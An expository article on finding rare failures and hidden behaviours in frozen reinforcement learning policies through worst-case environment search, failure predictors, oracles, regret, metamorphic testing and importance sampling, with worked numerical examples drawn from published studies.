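# Automated environment generation and adversarial agents for finding hidden behaviours in pretrained policies

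## Why a fixed test suite misses behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. Developers usually judge a finished policy by running it through a fixed set of test situations and averaging the scores. Automated environment generation and adversarial agents search for behaviour outside that set. A program builds or alters situations, or trains an opponent to hinder the policy, and keeps whatever makes the policy do something its developers have not seen. The policy being tested, called the target policy, stays frozen. These methods borrow heavily from software testing and from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would hardly notice but that cause a classifier to get them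 wrong.

Agents that perform well on average can still fail in particular environments. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019). They studied agents that search for a goal in a 3D maze, seen from a first-person view. Such agents had recently reached human level on average over randomly generated mazes. The researchers then optimised the layout, rather than drawing it at random, to find the mazes on which the agents did worst. They found mazes where the agents failed to reach the goal at all, and some of these were surprisingly simple.

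*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of this line of work, describes a derivative-free search that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. This appears to be the kind of search used to find the mazes. Such a search treats the agent as a black box. It proposes an environment setting, runs the agent, records the reward, and uses the scores so far to propose settings where the reward should be lower. The paper's chart of failure probability shows most mazes near the low end and a small fraction near 1, where the agent fails almost every time. Random sampling almost never found a maze from that small fraction. The failures persisted when the researchers removed many of the walls, so ordinary difficulty can't explain them. An engineer picking hard mazes by hand would probably have added walls rather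 than removed them.

Ruderman and colleagues also report that mazes that caused one agent to fail often did the same to others, including agents with significantly different architectures. This makes an unlucky training run a poor explanation. The cause is more likely something the agents shared, perhaps a bias in the mazes they trained on, though transfer alone doesn't show what it was. Because failures can transfer, a maze found against one agent is worth trying on the next.

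### Episodes, test cases and repertoires

An episode is one run of a policy from a starting condition until the task ends or time runs out. Before the episode the tester can set certain environment parameters, such as the position of the walls or the starting posture of a simulated body. One complete setting of them is a test case. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the starting condition as x and collect all the remaining randomness, which the tester can neither see nor control, in a variable Z. An indicator c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Two quantities follow:

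- f(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1), the chance of failure on one particular test case;
- p = E[c(X, Z)], the chance of failure when the test case X is itself drawn at random from the environment's usual distribution.

Because p is the average of f over test cases, policies with very different patterns of failure can have the same p. A policy with p = 0.001 might fail once in a thousand episodes on every maze, or it might fail every time on one maze in a thousand and never on the others. The DeepMind chart looks much more like the second pattern. The case for searching depends on failures being concentrated this way, because if every maze were equally likely to cause a failure, a search would find nothing that random sampling wouldn't.

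A policy's repertoire is everything it would do across the situations and instructions it could meet. How much of the repertoire the tests miss depends partly on how the policy was trained. If it was pretrained with a task reward, as the maze agents were, developers can at least measure how well it does the task. Unsupervised pretraining has no task reward. The agent might instead learn to produce many movements that an observer can tell apart, or to imitate a large body of unlabelled recordings. Nobody has then written down what the policy is for, so developers have much less to go on when they draw up tests in advance.

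### Three kinds of hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour is behaviour in a policy's repertoire that the existing test suite does not trigger. Whether a behaviour is hidden depends on the suite, so the maze failures stopped being hidden once someone had mazes that triggered them.

Failures at a known task are the easiest to look for, because success is already defined and a program can score every run. The maze failures are of this kind. So is a subtler case, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) illustrates with a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner of the maze, so a policy that has learned to go to the corner behaves almost exactly like one that has learned to find cheese. The difference shows only in a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The corner-seeking policy navigates competently, and most of the time it will get a full score on a suite built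 from ordinary training mazes.

Abilities nobody asked for are harder to detect, because they may not affect the score. For example, a legged robot might learn a hundred distinct movements without any task, including one that would let it climb out of its enclosure. A test of walking speed could run for a year without revealing this, even if the robot climbed in some of the runs. Someone first has to decide which behaviours are worth examining, or at least have a program measure the runs and flag unusual ones. There is little evidence on finding such abilities, because the maze agents and the driving and balancing agents in the experiments below each had a single task, and the searches looked for failures at that task.

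Behaviour tied to a rare trigger appears only when particular conditions coincide. If an environment has ten parameters, each with ten equally likely values, and a behaviour needs four of them to take exact values, a random test case meets the condition once in 10,000 draws on average. Such a behaviour is also hard to find by guided search. A search that minimises reward can start with a maze that is somewhat bad for the agent and change it to make it worse. But if a run that meets three of the four conditions looks normal, the search has no signal that it is close. Uesato and colleagues encounter a version of this problem even with ordinary failures, where a rare yes-or-no outcome provides little signal for optimisation.

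These kinds overlap, since a trigger can cause an ordinary task failure or reveal an ability nobody knew about. They are still worth separating, because success at finding one kind is weak evidence of success at finding the others.

### How often random tests miss

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of random test runs and the tester will recognise it on sight. One run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chances multiply, and the probability that all n of them miss is

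(1 − p)^n.

A behaviour that occurs on average once in a thousand runs has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand random runs (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368). More generally, if a behaviour occurs with probability p per run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. Running 1/p tests therefore leaves about a 37% chance of a miss, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p tests.

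| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 99% | about 330,000 |

The last row comes from a real agent. Uesato and colleagues trained a policy to keep a simulated humanoid body on its feet, and after 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in 110,000. Spending as many episodes on testing as on training would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall at all. They make the general point with a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles. (The reverse calculation, from a clean record to an upper limit on p, is a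 matter for estimating what a search has missed.)

The formula overstates a fixed suite's chance of finding a failure, because it assumes a fresh random draw every time. Suppose 1,000 episodes are spent on a fixed list of 100 mazes, ten runs each, and the policy fails completely on one maze in a thousand. The repeats add nothing, because the policy can still handle any maze it handled the first time. The chance of a miss is 0.999^100, or 90%, whereas 1,000 different mazes would reduce it to 37%. Running the same list again next month leaves it at 90%. If the maze generator can't produce the layout that causes the failure, p is zero for that test and no number of runs will help.

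Finding a behaviour depends as much on recognising it as on sampling it. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs and the tester's rule catches it in a fraction d of those, the chance of detecting it in any one run is pd. With p = 0.001, the chance of missing it over 1,000 runs is about 37% if the rule always catches it, and about 61% if d = 0.5. For an ability nobody thought to look for, d may be close to zero.

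A large repertoire makes the problem even worse. If a policy has 50 hidden behaviours, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any run, a tester should expect to miss about 18 of them in 1,000 random runs. Finding the other 32 or so would look productive, and everyone might well conclude that testing was complete.

### What an average conceals

A benchmark score can hide a rare failure even when the failure occurs during testing. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of ordinary runs, but one run in a thousand is of a type on which it always fails. These failures lower the overall success rate from 95% to about 94.9%. With 1,000 test runs, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.7 percentage points, roughly seven times the drop, so the drop can't be detected from the overall score.

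Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how far agents' performance in extreme environments can differ from their average. In one game, four agents harvest resources that grow back faster when other resources are nearby. Their average reward was 0.61. A search over arrangements of walls and resources found one where the reward fell to 0.05, because the resources were so scattered that none grew back faster, and another where it rose to 0.92. In a small racing game, the search found a rare track, full of sharp and unexpected corners, that made the agent crash consistently. The crashes are stronger evidence of a fault in the policy than the low reward is, since a world with scattered resources presumably offers less to any agent.

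The same racing game shows that average reward can also rank policies in the wrong order. Everett and colleagues trained new agents on tracks where crashes were likely, and the crash rate dropped from 0.11 to 0.04. Average reward also dropped, by 5%, because the new agents drove more slowly. A developer choosing by average reward would pick the agent that crashes nearly three times as often. This happens because the game's reward function penalises crashes only lightly, and averaging the rewards keeps that weighting.

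A longer fixed list of tests helps with common failures, but good results on known cases can be poor evidence of how a policy will behave in new ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that standard agents in a gridworld, a simple environment of square cells, did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new environments even after near-optimal performance on 1,000 training environments.

### What changes when a search picks the tests

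A search for failures can show that a behaviour occurs and give an example, but it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs, as a random sample would. If a search tries 60 mazes and the agent fails on 50, 83% is not the failure rate a user should expect, because the search targeted mazes where the agent was likely to fail. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that a successful attack by a trained opponent puts a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is, meaning the worst case is at least this bad. The policies in that work performed well on average against ordinary and random opponents but extremely poorly against the trained ones, even though the trained opponents did not look challenging to humans.

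A search that finds no failures does not show that a policy is sound, because the search may have been too weak to find them. Kohli and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, many of which looked robust under weak attacks but scored essentially 0% under stronger ones. An empty result is about as reliable as the search's record of finding faults in policies known to have them.

Selection also produces false findings. If a policy fails 1% of the time on every maze and is run once on each of 10,000 mazes, it will fail on about 100 of them. A search that doesn't repeat its runs will report those 100 as mazes the policy always fails. Rerunning each reported maze many times with fresh randomness takes little compute and exposes these chance failures. The findings that remain should be mazes with a failure probability near 1, or tracks that consistently make the agent crash.

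The search can't show whether anyone will ever encounter the failing maze. Kohli and colleagues stress that such failures can arise naturally, without a malicious designer, when a policy has not generalised. That is a reason to take a strange maze seriously, but to decide how seriously, the tester has to consider how often such mazes occur in use.

The search methods fall into a handful of families:

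- Failure predictors learn from past runs which test cases look risky, and spend the expensive runs there.
- Fuzzing and evolutionary search mutate test cases in large numbers and keep the promising ones.
- Regret-based generation looks for environments where the policy does much worse than another policy could, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) does by editing maze levels for training.
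- Quality-diversity search keeps the best example in each cell of a grid of features, so that the findings differ from one another.
- Adversarial policies are agents trained to make a frozen target policy fail by acting in the same environment.
- Auditor models are language models that design situations for another model, run them and report what they find.

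## Setting up a test: what may vary, what counts as a finding, and which tests are fair

Before a search starts, the tester has to decide which parts of the environment may vary, which runs count as findings, and which test cases are fair to the policy. Each decision can change the number of failures found even if the policy stays the same, so readers need to know all three to interpret a failure count.

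### The test space

The test space is the set of all test cases the generator can produce. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on three test spaces of very different sizes. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the right-hand hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. CARLA is a detailed simulator of city driving.

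| Environment | Contents of a test case | Numbers the search changed | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 numbers: the car's starting position and velocity | 1 (position) | the car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps |
| BipedalWalker | 15 numbers, including the terrain | 15 | the robot falls within 300 steps |
| CARLA | 66 numbers, including the route, the weather, the car's starting state and the positions of other vehicles | 63 | the car collides or has not arrived within 200 steps |

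The MountainCar space leaves out the engine's power, the strength of gravity and the shape of the hills, so a policy that would fail with a slightly weaker engine can pass every test. The researchers also held the velocity fixed, which leaves only one dimension, and a few thousand evenly spaced starts would probably cover it about as well as any search method. The BipedalWalker space varies the ground but not the robot's weight or motors, and nothing pushes the robot while it walks. The CARLA space is much richer, but for the other vehicles it sets only their starting positions, so a tester can't make one brake suddenly ten seconds later. Kang and colleagues' description of it mentions no pedestrians or faulty sensors. Tests also take longer in a richer space. In 12 hours, random testing got through about 627,000 test cases in MountainCar and about 2,400 in CARLA.

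A test can vary many numbers and still cover a narrow range of situations. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested a simulated humanoid with 47 numbers per test case, but each number could shift the robot's standing pose or initial movement by at most 0.01, so the robot started every test standing almost normally.

In all these spaces, the tester chooses the test case before the run and changes nothing during it. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) explains that changing the surroundings mid-run can produce a sequence of events that could not happen, and a failure there may be irrelevant to real driving. The restriction also rules out some events that do happen, such as a gust of wind or a sensor breaking halfway through.

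### Gimitest: changing what the simulator normally fixes

Many simulators offer no standard way to set even the starting conditions. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, describe an open-source tool of that name that works around this. Simulators built to the widely used Gymnasium interface have two main functions. One, called reset, begins an episode, and the other, called step, carries out an action and returns the next observation and reward. Gimitest wraps both functions so that the tester's own code runs before and after each call. That code can:

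- set the starting state;
- change attributes of the environment such as gravity, the mass of a cart or the length of a pole, at the start or during the run;
- alter what the policy observes, to imitate a faulty sensor or an attacker;
- check the oracle at every step and record the policy's actions.

The tool also handles environments with several agents. In the board game Connect Four, for example, Gross and colleagues varied the position of the opponent's first disc. In Lunar Lander, where a policy must land a spacecraft on a pad, they fixed the landscape and varied only the initial push, between −1,000 and 1,000 in each of two directions. Lin and colleagues used the same environment with pushes of up to 1,500. Their space has 2.25 times the area, and the extra area is all stronger pushes, so the two studies' failure rates can't be compared directly.

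Gross and colleagues demonstrate what the tool can do but don't measure whether testers find more with it. They haven't studied it with outside simulators such as CARLA, and it can't yet run tests in parallel. A tester who uses it to double the gravity still has to find out whether any policy could land at that gravity.

### Failure predicates and reward thresholds

An oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a finding. The simplest kind is a failure predicate, a yes-or-no condition on the states of a run, like those in the last column of the table. A program can check it with little computation, and two testers will get the same answer. But it misses any fault the condition doesn't cover. For example, a walker that staggers for 300 steps and falls on the next one passes, and so does a car that comes within a centimetre of another vehicle. The CARLA predicate also treats a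 late arrival as a failure, so its count mixes slow driving with dangerous driving.

Pang and colleagues look for crashes rather than using a stricter oracle that flags any action that looks out of place. They tested how often such actions cause collisions by taking a driving policy in CARLA and forcing the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of a 100-frame run. Overriding a single frame caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and overriding half the frames caused one in only 11.5% of runs. Since the policy recovers so easily, the stricter oracle would mostly flag harmless moments. Looking only for crashes suits a search for accidents, but in a search for abilities nobody asked for, it would miss odd actions that might be worth seeing.

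A reward threshold counts a run as a failure if the total reward falls below a chosen number. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the policy has to swing up to a target height. The policy loses a point at every step and the threshold is −100, so a run fails if the swing takes more than about 100 steps. The tested policy averaged about −81. Two-hour searches found about 1,184 "safety failures" in Acrobot, compared with 77 to 252 in each of the four other environments. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of threshold, since reaching the target height at step 110 is not dangerous.

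A threshold also can't separate a weak policy from a hard test case, and it misses anything the reward function doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues point out that in CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, all successful runs earn the same reward. A run in which the pole almost fell therefore scores the same as one in which it barely moved.

### Regret against a reference policy

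Regret deals with hard test cases by asking how much better another policy could have done. Write V(π, x) for the average total reward that policy π earns on test case x. The regret of the target policy π on x is

regret(π, x) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, x) − V(π, x).

If even the best policy earns little on x, the target's regret is small however low its reward. In most environments nobody knows the best policy, so testers substitute a reference policy, π_ref:

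estimated regret(π, x) = V(π_ref, x) − V(π, x).

The reference can't do better than the best policy, so the estimate can't exceed the true regret. Suppose the best possible average on a test case is 90, the reference gets 70 and the target gets 60. The true regret is 30 and the estimate is 10. If the reference gets only 50, the estimate is −10, although the true regret is still 30. A positive estimate therefore shows that the target could have done better, but a zero or negative one is inconclusive. The bound holds only for averages, because in a noisy environment the reference may win a single run by luck, so the measured gap can exceed the true regret.

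Some generators build environments to maximise estimated regret, but this score misses any fault that the target shares with the reference, and anything the reward doesn't measure. It also needs a task reward, which policies pretrained without a task don't have.

### Comparing related test cases

Metamorphic testing can be used when a tester doesn't know the correct behaviour but knows how it should change when the test case changes. The tester checks whether the results of different runs are related in the expected way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. Its answer for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its answer for n, which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of either.

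Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, apply the method to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They run a test case, alter it, run it again and measure the distance d between the two paths of the robot's hand. Their measure is the Fréchet distance. If two points move forward along the two paths at freely chosen speeds, it is the length of the shortest cord that could join them the whole way. They check five relations, in which δ, α and β are tolerances set by the tester:

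- Replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick", should barely change the path: d ≤ δ.
- Adding an object far from the target object should barely change it: d ≤ δ.
- Slightly changing the lighting should barely change it: d ≤ δ.
- Negating the instruction should change the path: d ≥ δ.
- Moving the target object by a distance m should change the path by a comparable amount: αm ≤ d ≤ βm.

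The study covers 9,320 pairs of runs across five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. Benchmarks usually check only the final state, such as whether the robot ends up holding the apple, so they miss a robot that knocks something over on the way. Valle and colleagues report that their relations detected several types of failure besides uncompleted tasks, but they still recommend using the relations together with final-state checks.

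A policy that is wrong in the same way twice satisfies a consistency relation. For example, the synonym check passes if the robot reaches for the same wrong object whichever verb it receives. The negation check passes even if the robot picks up the apple after being told not to, as long as it takes a different route. The checks can also raise false alarms, because a robot may have two equally good routes to the same object. The tolerance δ has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs, but a tester who raises it to avoid false alarms will miss small faults. For agents built on language models, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) avoids the problem of different routes by comparing end states. For example, two requests form a pair if they should result in the same booked meeting, however the agent books it.

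Another relation compares a test case with an easier version of itself. Using an earlier method from Eniser and colleagues, Gross and colleagues looked for CartPole starts that the policy handled, then reduced the pole's starting angle. They counted a bug whenever the policy failed the easier start, and found more than 100. This oracle is useful because the easier case should be solvable if the policy has already solved a harder one, but the tester has to be right about which case is easier. A pole that leans left while swinging right is returning to upright, while a pole that starts upright with the same swing is already falling, so the smaller angle may be the harder start.

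### Comparing an agent with a policy trained on its own tests

Regret needs a reference policy, and training a good one from scratch can cost as much as training the target did. He and colleagues get one more cheaply from the target's own test records. They call the approach self-referential differential testing (differential testing means running two systems on the same input and comparing the results). Their tool, Delta, works in two phases:

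1. A two-hour search looks for ordinary safety failures and records every state, action and reward along the way.
2. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without any new interaction, turns these records into a second policy, the challenger. A second two-hour search then mutates starting states and runs both policies from each one.

Delta reports an "optimality bug" whenever

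R(challenger) > R(target) + δ,

where R is the total reward of the run. The researchers set δ to 0, so any advantage counts, however small. The method relies on the target's records containing both successes and failures, from which the challenger can piece together a better run than the target managed.

Delta found an average of about 2,518 optimality bugs per environment across five simple control tasks. The 3,752 bugs it found in MountainCar fell into only 58 of the cells into which the researchers divided the starting states. He and colleagues grouped the target's behaviour in these runs by similarity and found three or four patterns. In Acrobot, the challenger's average reward was slightly worse than the target's, yet it beat the target from 5,450 starting states. Two policies of similar strength will each win from many starts, so many of these bugs may be differences of a step or two.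 Other search methods given the same challenger also found many bugs, up to 1,959 in MountainCar, so much of Delta's bug count comes from the oracle rather than its search method.

Further training gave better evidence that the findings matter. The researchers trained each target further on the runs where the challenger had won, and the average reward rose in all five environments, by about 12% in the best case. A new search for safety failures in Acrobot then found 265, down from 1,184.

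With δ at 0, the oracle depends on the environment behaving identically every time. For a version of a hopping-robot task with random wind, He and colleagues ran each policy five times per starting state and reported a bug only if the challenger's rewards were significantly higher at the 5% level. They found about 88 bugs. Some chance results still pass a 5% test, so these findings need rerunning too.

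The challenger has learned only from what the target did. If the target never brakes in a certain situation, the records contain no example of braking there. The learning algorithm that found the most bugs also keeps the challenger close to recorded actions, which makes it more likely to miss the same options as the target. He and colleagues accept that their counts are a lower bound and that the challenger may miss faults in a region the first search neglected. A challenger's failure to win shows only that one policy, trained on the target's own behaviour, did no better than the target, so they are wrong to say it confirms that the target is near-optimal.

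### Which tests are fair

If a generator puts a car one metre from a wall at full speed, every driver will crash, so the crash isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy. Lin and colleagues call a test case valid if at least one sequence of actions passes it. This definition is generous, because it includes tests that a driver can pass only by knowing something they can't see. For example, some sequence of actions would avoid a vehicle hidden behind a lorry, but a driver who can't see the vehicle has no reason to choose it. True regret has the same weakness, because the best policy it compares against can be different for every test case.

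To show that their test cases are valid, Lin and colleagues verified that the hardest ones in each range can be solved. This check assumes that they picked the hardest cases correctly. For the humanoid, they place the hardest cases at the corners of the test space, but a 47-dimensional space has about 140 trillion corners, so they can't have tried them all. They also published agents for three of their four environments so that others can check the failures.

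It is impractical to check by hand whether each of thousands of CARLA traffic scenes is solvable, so Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy with a low failure rate on each test case that the target fails. They accept the failure only if the second policy succeeds. A success is strong evidence that the case is solvable, because it shows a sequence of actions that works (provided the traffic behaves the same way in both runs). If the second policy also fails, the test case may be impossible or merely hard.

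Suppose a search returns 100 test cases that the target fails, and that 80 of them are in fact solvable:

| | Second policy succeeds | Second policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 50 accepted | 30 discarded |
| Impossible | 0 | 20 discarded |

The check removes all 20 impossible cases, but it also discards 30 real failures. The tester sees only that the check accepted 50 cases and discarded 50. The 30 discarded failures are likely to be among the hardest cases, since two separately trained policies failed them.

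The loss depends on how much the two policies' failures overlap. On random CARLA test cases, Kang and colleagues' target fails 7.2% of the time and their second policy 2.5%, or about 72 and 25 failures per 1,000 cases. If the policies fail independently, they share about two of those failures, and the check discards almost nothing. If the target fails every case that the second policy fails, the check discards 25 of the 72, or 35%. The mazes that defeated several of DeepMind's agents suggest that overlap can be large. In MountainCar and BipedalWalker, the second policy never failed under random testing, but a search for hard cases may still find some that the policy can't handle.

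Researchers sometimes disagree about which test cases are impossible. Kang and colleagues fixed the car's velocity in MountainCar to avoid invalid test cases, giving as an example a start at the bottom of the valley with zero velocity. Lin and colleagues use the same limit of 200 steps to reach position 0.5, but they name almost exactly that start as the hardest case in their test space and say they verified that it can be solved. A demonstrated solution should outweigh an assumption that none exists. If Lin and colleagues are right, fixing the velocity excluded a fair test, and probably one of the most informative.

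Kang and colleagues call their check conservative, which is sensible for comparing search methods because impossible test cases would inflate the crash counts. But for someone deciding whether to deploy a policy, discarding a real failure is worse than keeping an impossible case. That tester would do better to mark the cases that both policies fail as undecided and try them on other policies. In a maze, no policy is needed, because a path-finding program can check whether a route to the goal exists and is short enough to finish in time.

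## Random sampling and failure predictors trained on weaker agents

Random sampling draws test cases from the environment's usual distribution and runs the target policy on each. It is the baseline that every search method has to beat. It needs no model of the policy, its runs can go in parallel, and the fraction that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p. The first failure takes 1/p runs on average. Estimating p takes more runs, because the relative standard error after k failures is roughly 1/√k. Estimating p to within a factor of three with 95% confidence takes about 5/p runs, and reaching a 10% relative standard error takes about 100/p.

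Whether random sampling is enough therefore depends on how rare the failures are and how long each run takes. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated driving task, the median agent hit a wall on about one track in 1,000, and random testing took 2.7 hours on average to find a crash. At that rate, 5/p runs would take about 14 hours, so a tester could leave the simulator on overnight and would not need a more sophisticated method. Their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Finding a fall took 77 hours on average, and 5/p runs would take about 16 days.

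### Learning which starts are risky

A failure predictor is a model that estimates f(x), the chance that the policy fails on test case x, without running the policy. If testers knew f exactly, they could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the test case with the highest f. In practice they have to train a neural network to approximate f, and the network needs examples of failures. Running the finished humanoid policy for as many episodes as its training took would produce only about three failures.

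Uesato and colleagues take their examples from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. These episodes were already run to train the agent, so no extra ones are needed. Each record contains the starting condition x, whether the episode ended in failure, and a description θ of the agent at that moment, which covers how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. The network learns to predict failure from x and θ. They leave out the earliest episodes, because the agent fails very often in them, and keep the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

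They explain why this could work with a simplified case. Suppose the chance of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is how hard the start is and h is how weak the agent is. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, its episodes contain 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. They reveal little about h for the final agent, but the search doesn't need h, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

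The search itself is short:

1. Draw n starting conditions from the usual distribution (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Score each one with the predictor, which takes far less time than an episode.
3. Run the policy from the start with the highest score.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw n new starts and repeat.

Drawing new starts each time prevents the search from using all its episodes on one badly overrated start. With a larger n, the search relies more on the predictor, which helped here. In the humanoid search, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 173 with n at 1,000 to 33 at 10,000 and 11 at 100,000.

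The table gives the expected number of episodes to the first failure, taking the median over five agents for each task. "Replay" means rerunning the starts that caused failures during training, an obvious alternative that takes little compute.

| | Random sampling | Replay | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | found none | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Replay did badly in driving partly because the agent had trained on sharper turns than the test tracks contain, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the recorded failure cases still made the agent fail. Unlike replay, the predictor can propose starting conditions the agent has never encountered.

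The predictor reduces testing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of episodes. Finding a humanoid fall took six minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster than random testing rather than thousands of times faster. Finding a fall still took 33 episodes, so the selected starts made the policy fall only about 3% of the time on average. The tester should therefore rerun a failing start before treating it as a reliable failure.

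### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate p from tests that deliberately favour risky starts. Write u(x) for the probability of drawing x in normal use and q(x) for the probability of drawing it in the test, which statisticians call the proposal distribution. Each run gets the weight w(x) = u(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average of weight times outcome:

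p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

If the test draws a start ten times as often as normal use would, a failure there counts for a tenth. The q's cancel when we take the expected value:

Σ q(x) · [u(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ u(x) · f(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every start where the policy can fail. A poor predictor then only makes the estimate less precise.

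It seems natural to sample each start in proportion to u(x)·f(x), but this turns out to be a bad choice. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum

Σ u(x)² · f(x) / q(x),

which equals p under random sampling. Put q(x) = u(x)·f(x)/p into it and the result is p times the share of starts where f is above zero. If every start carries even a tiny risk, the sum is p again, and the clever proposal is exactly as imprecise as random sampling. It sends so few runs to the safe-looking starts that a rare failure there arrives with an enormous weight. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal is proportional to u(x)·√f(x), which moves runs towards the risky starts less sharply. (If each start either always fails or never does, √f equals f, and the tester should sample only the failing starts.)

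Suppose the test space has two regions:

| | Easy region | Hard region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal use | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of failure per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share × √(chance of failure) | 0.00099 | 0.00100 |
| Share of test runs | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Weight of each run | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

The true failure rate is about 0.000101, so random sampling would produce an average of about one failure in 10,000 runs. The square-root proposal puts about half the runs in the hard region, where about 50 fail on average. The raw failure rate is then 0.5%, about 50 times too high, but weighting each of these failures by 0.0199 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0199 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0001. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 20% of the true rate, compared with about 100% for random sampling, which would need about 25 times as many runs to match it.

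In the real experiments, Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Driving took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random sampling, and the humanoid took 15,000 and 510,000. These gains, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the gains in finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for every kind of failure rather than finding just one.

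A practical use of failure predictors is choosing which version of a policy to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those agents. In the median of five repeats, random testing picked an agent that fell once in 30,000 episodes, while the predictor-based method picked one that fell once in 100,000. The last agent in training fell once in 50,000, so more training had not always made the policy safer.

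### When the estimate is unbiased and still wrong

An unbiased estimate can be too low nearly every time. Suppose the easy region in the example actually fails once in 10,000 runs, which makes the true overall rate about 0.0002, but the predictor puts the region's failure rate at one in ten billion. The test then sends only about 98 of 10,000 runs to the easy region. About 99% of the time, none of those runs fails and the estimate is near 0.0001, half the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single failure with a weight of about 101 raises the estimate to about 0.01, some 50 times too high. The average over many repeats is correct, but a tester runs the test once and will probably get the low estimate, with nothing in the data to suggest a problem.

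Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictors covered all the important failures, since the estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. That is a fair inference, but they could check the estimates only because they had also run up to 20 million random episodes. Testers who can't run that many still have some protection. The humanoid predictor scores a starting condition closer to one half if it is unlike anything in the training data, so unfamiliar starts are treated as risky. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random sampling alongside the predictor and using the random-sampling estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

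Another remedy is to mix some of the usual distribution into the proposal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does it when certifying the safe starting states of a control system. If a tenth of the runs come from normal use, no weight can exceed ten, which limits the damage a bad predictor can do. In the example above, the easy region would then get about 1,080 runs. The overestimates would be far less extreme, but the test would still miss the easy region's failures about 90% of the time, and mixing would not show where the predictor is wrong.

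### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

Training a failure predictor on weaker agents assumes that they fail in roughly the same situations as the final agent. Uesato and colleagues say the approach is insufficient if they don't. Later work provides mixed evidence on whether the assumption holds.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, repeated the comparison with new agents on three tasks: parking a car among other cars, walking as a humanoid, and driving from camera images. Each method proposed 100 test cases. Random sampling found about one failure per task. Uesato and colleagues' procedure found 13 in parking and 5 in driving, but only 1 for the humanoid, which was no better than random sampling. Two differences from the earlier experiments may explain the humanoid result. Biagiola and Tonella counted a start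 as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs, which would rule out starts that cause a fall 3% of the time. Their training log also had about 7,000 episodes instead of hundreds of thousands.

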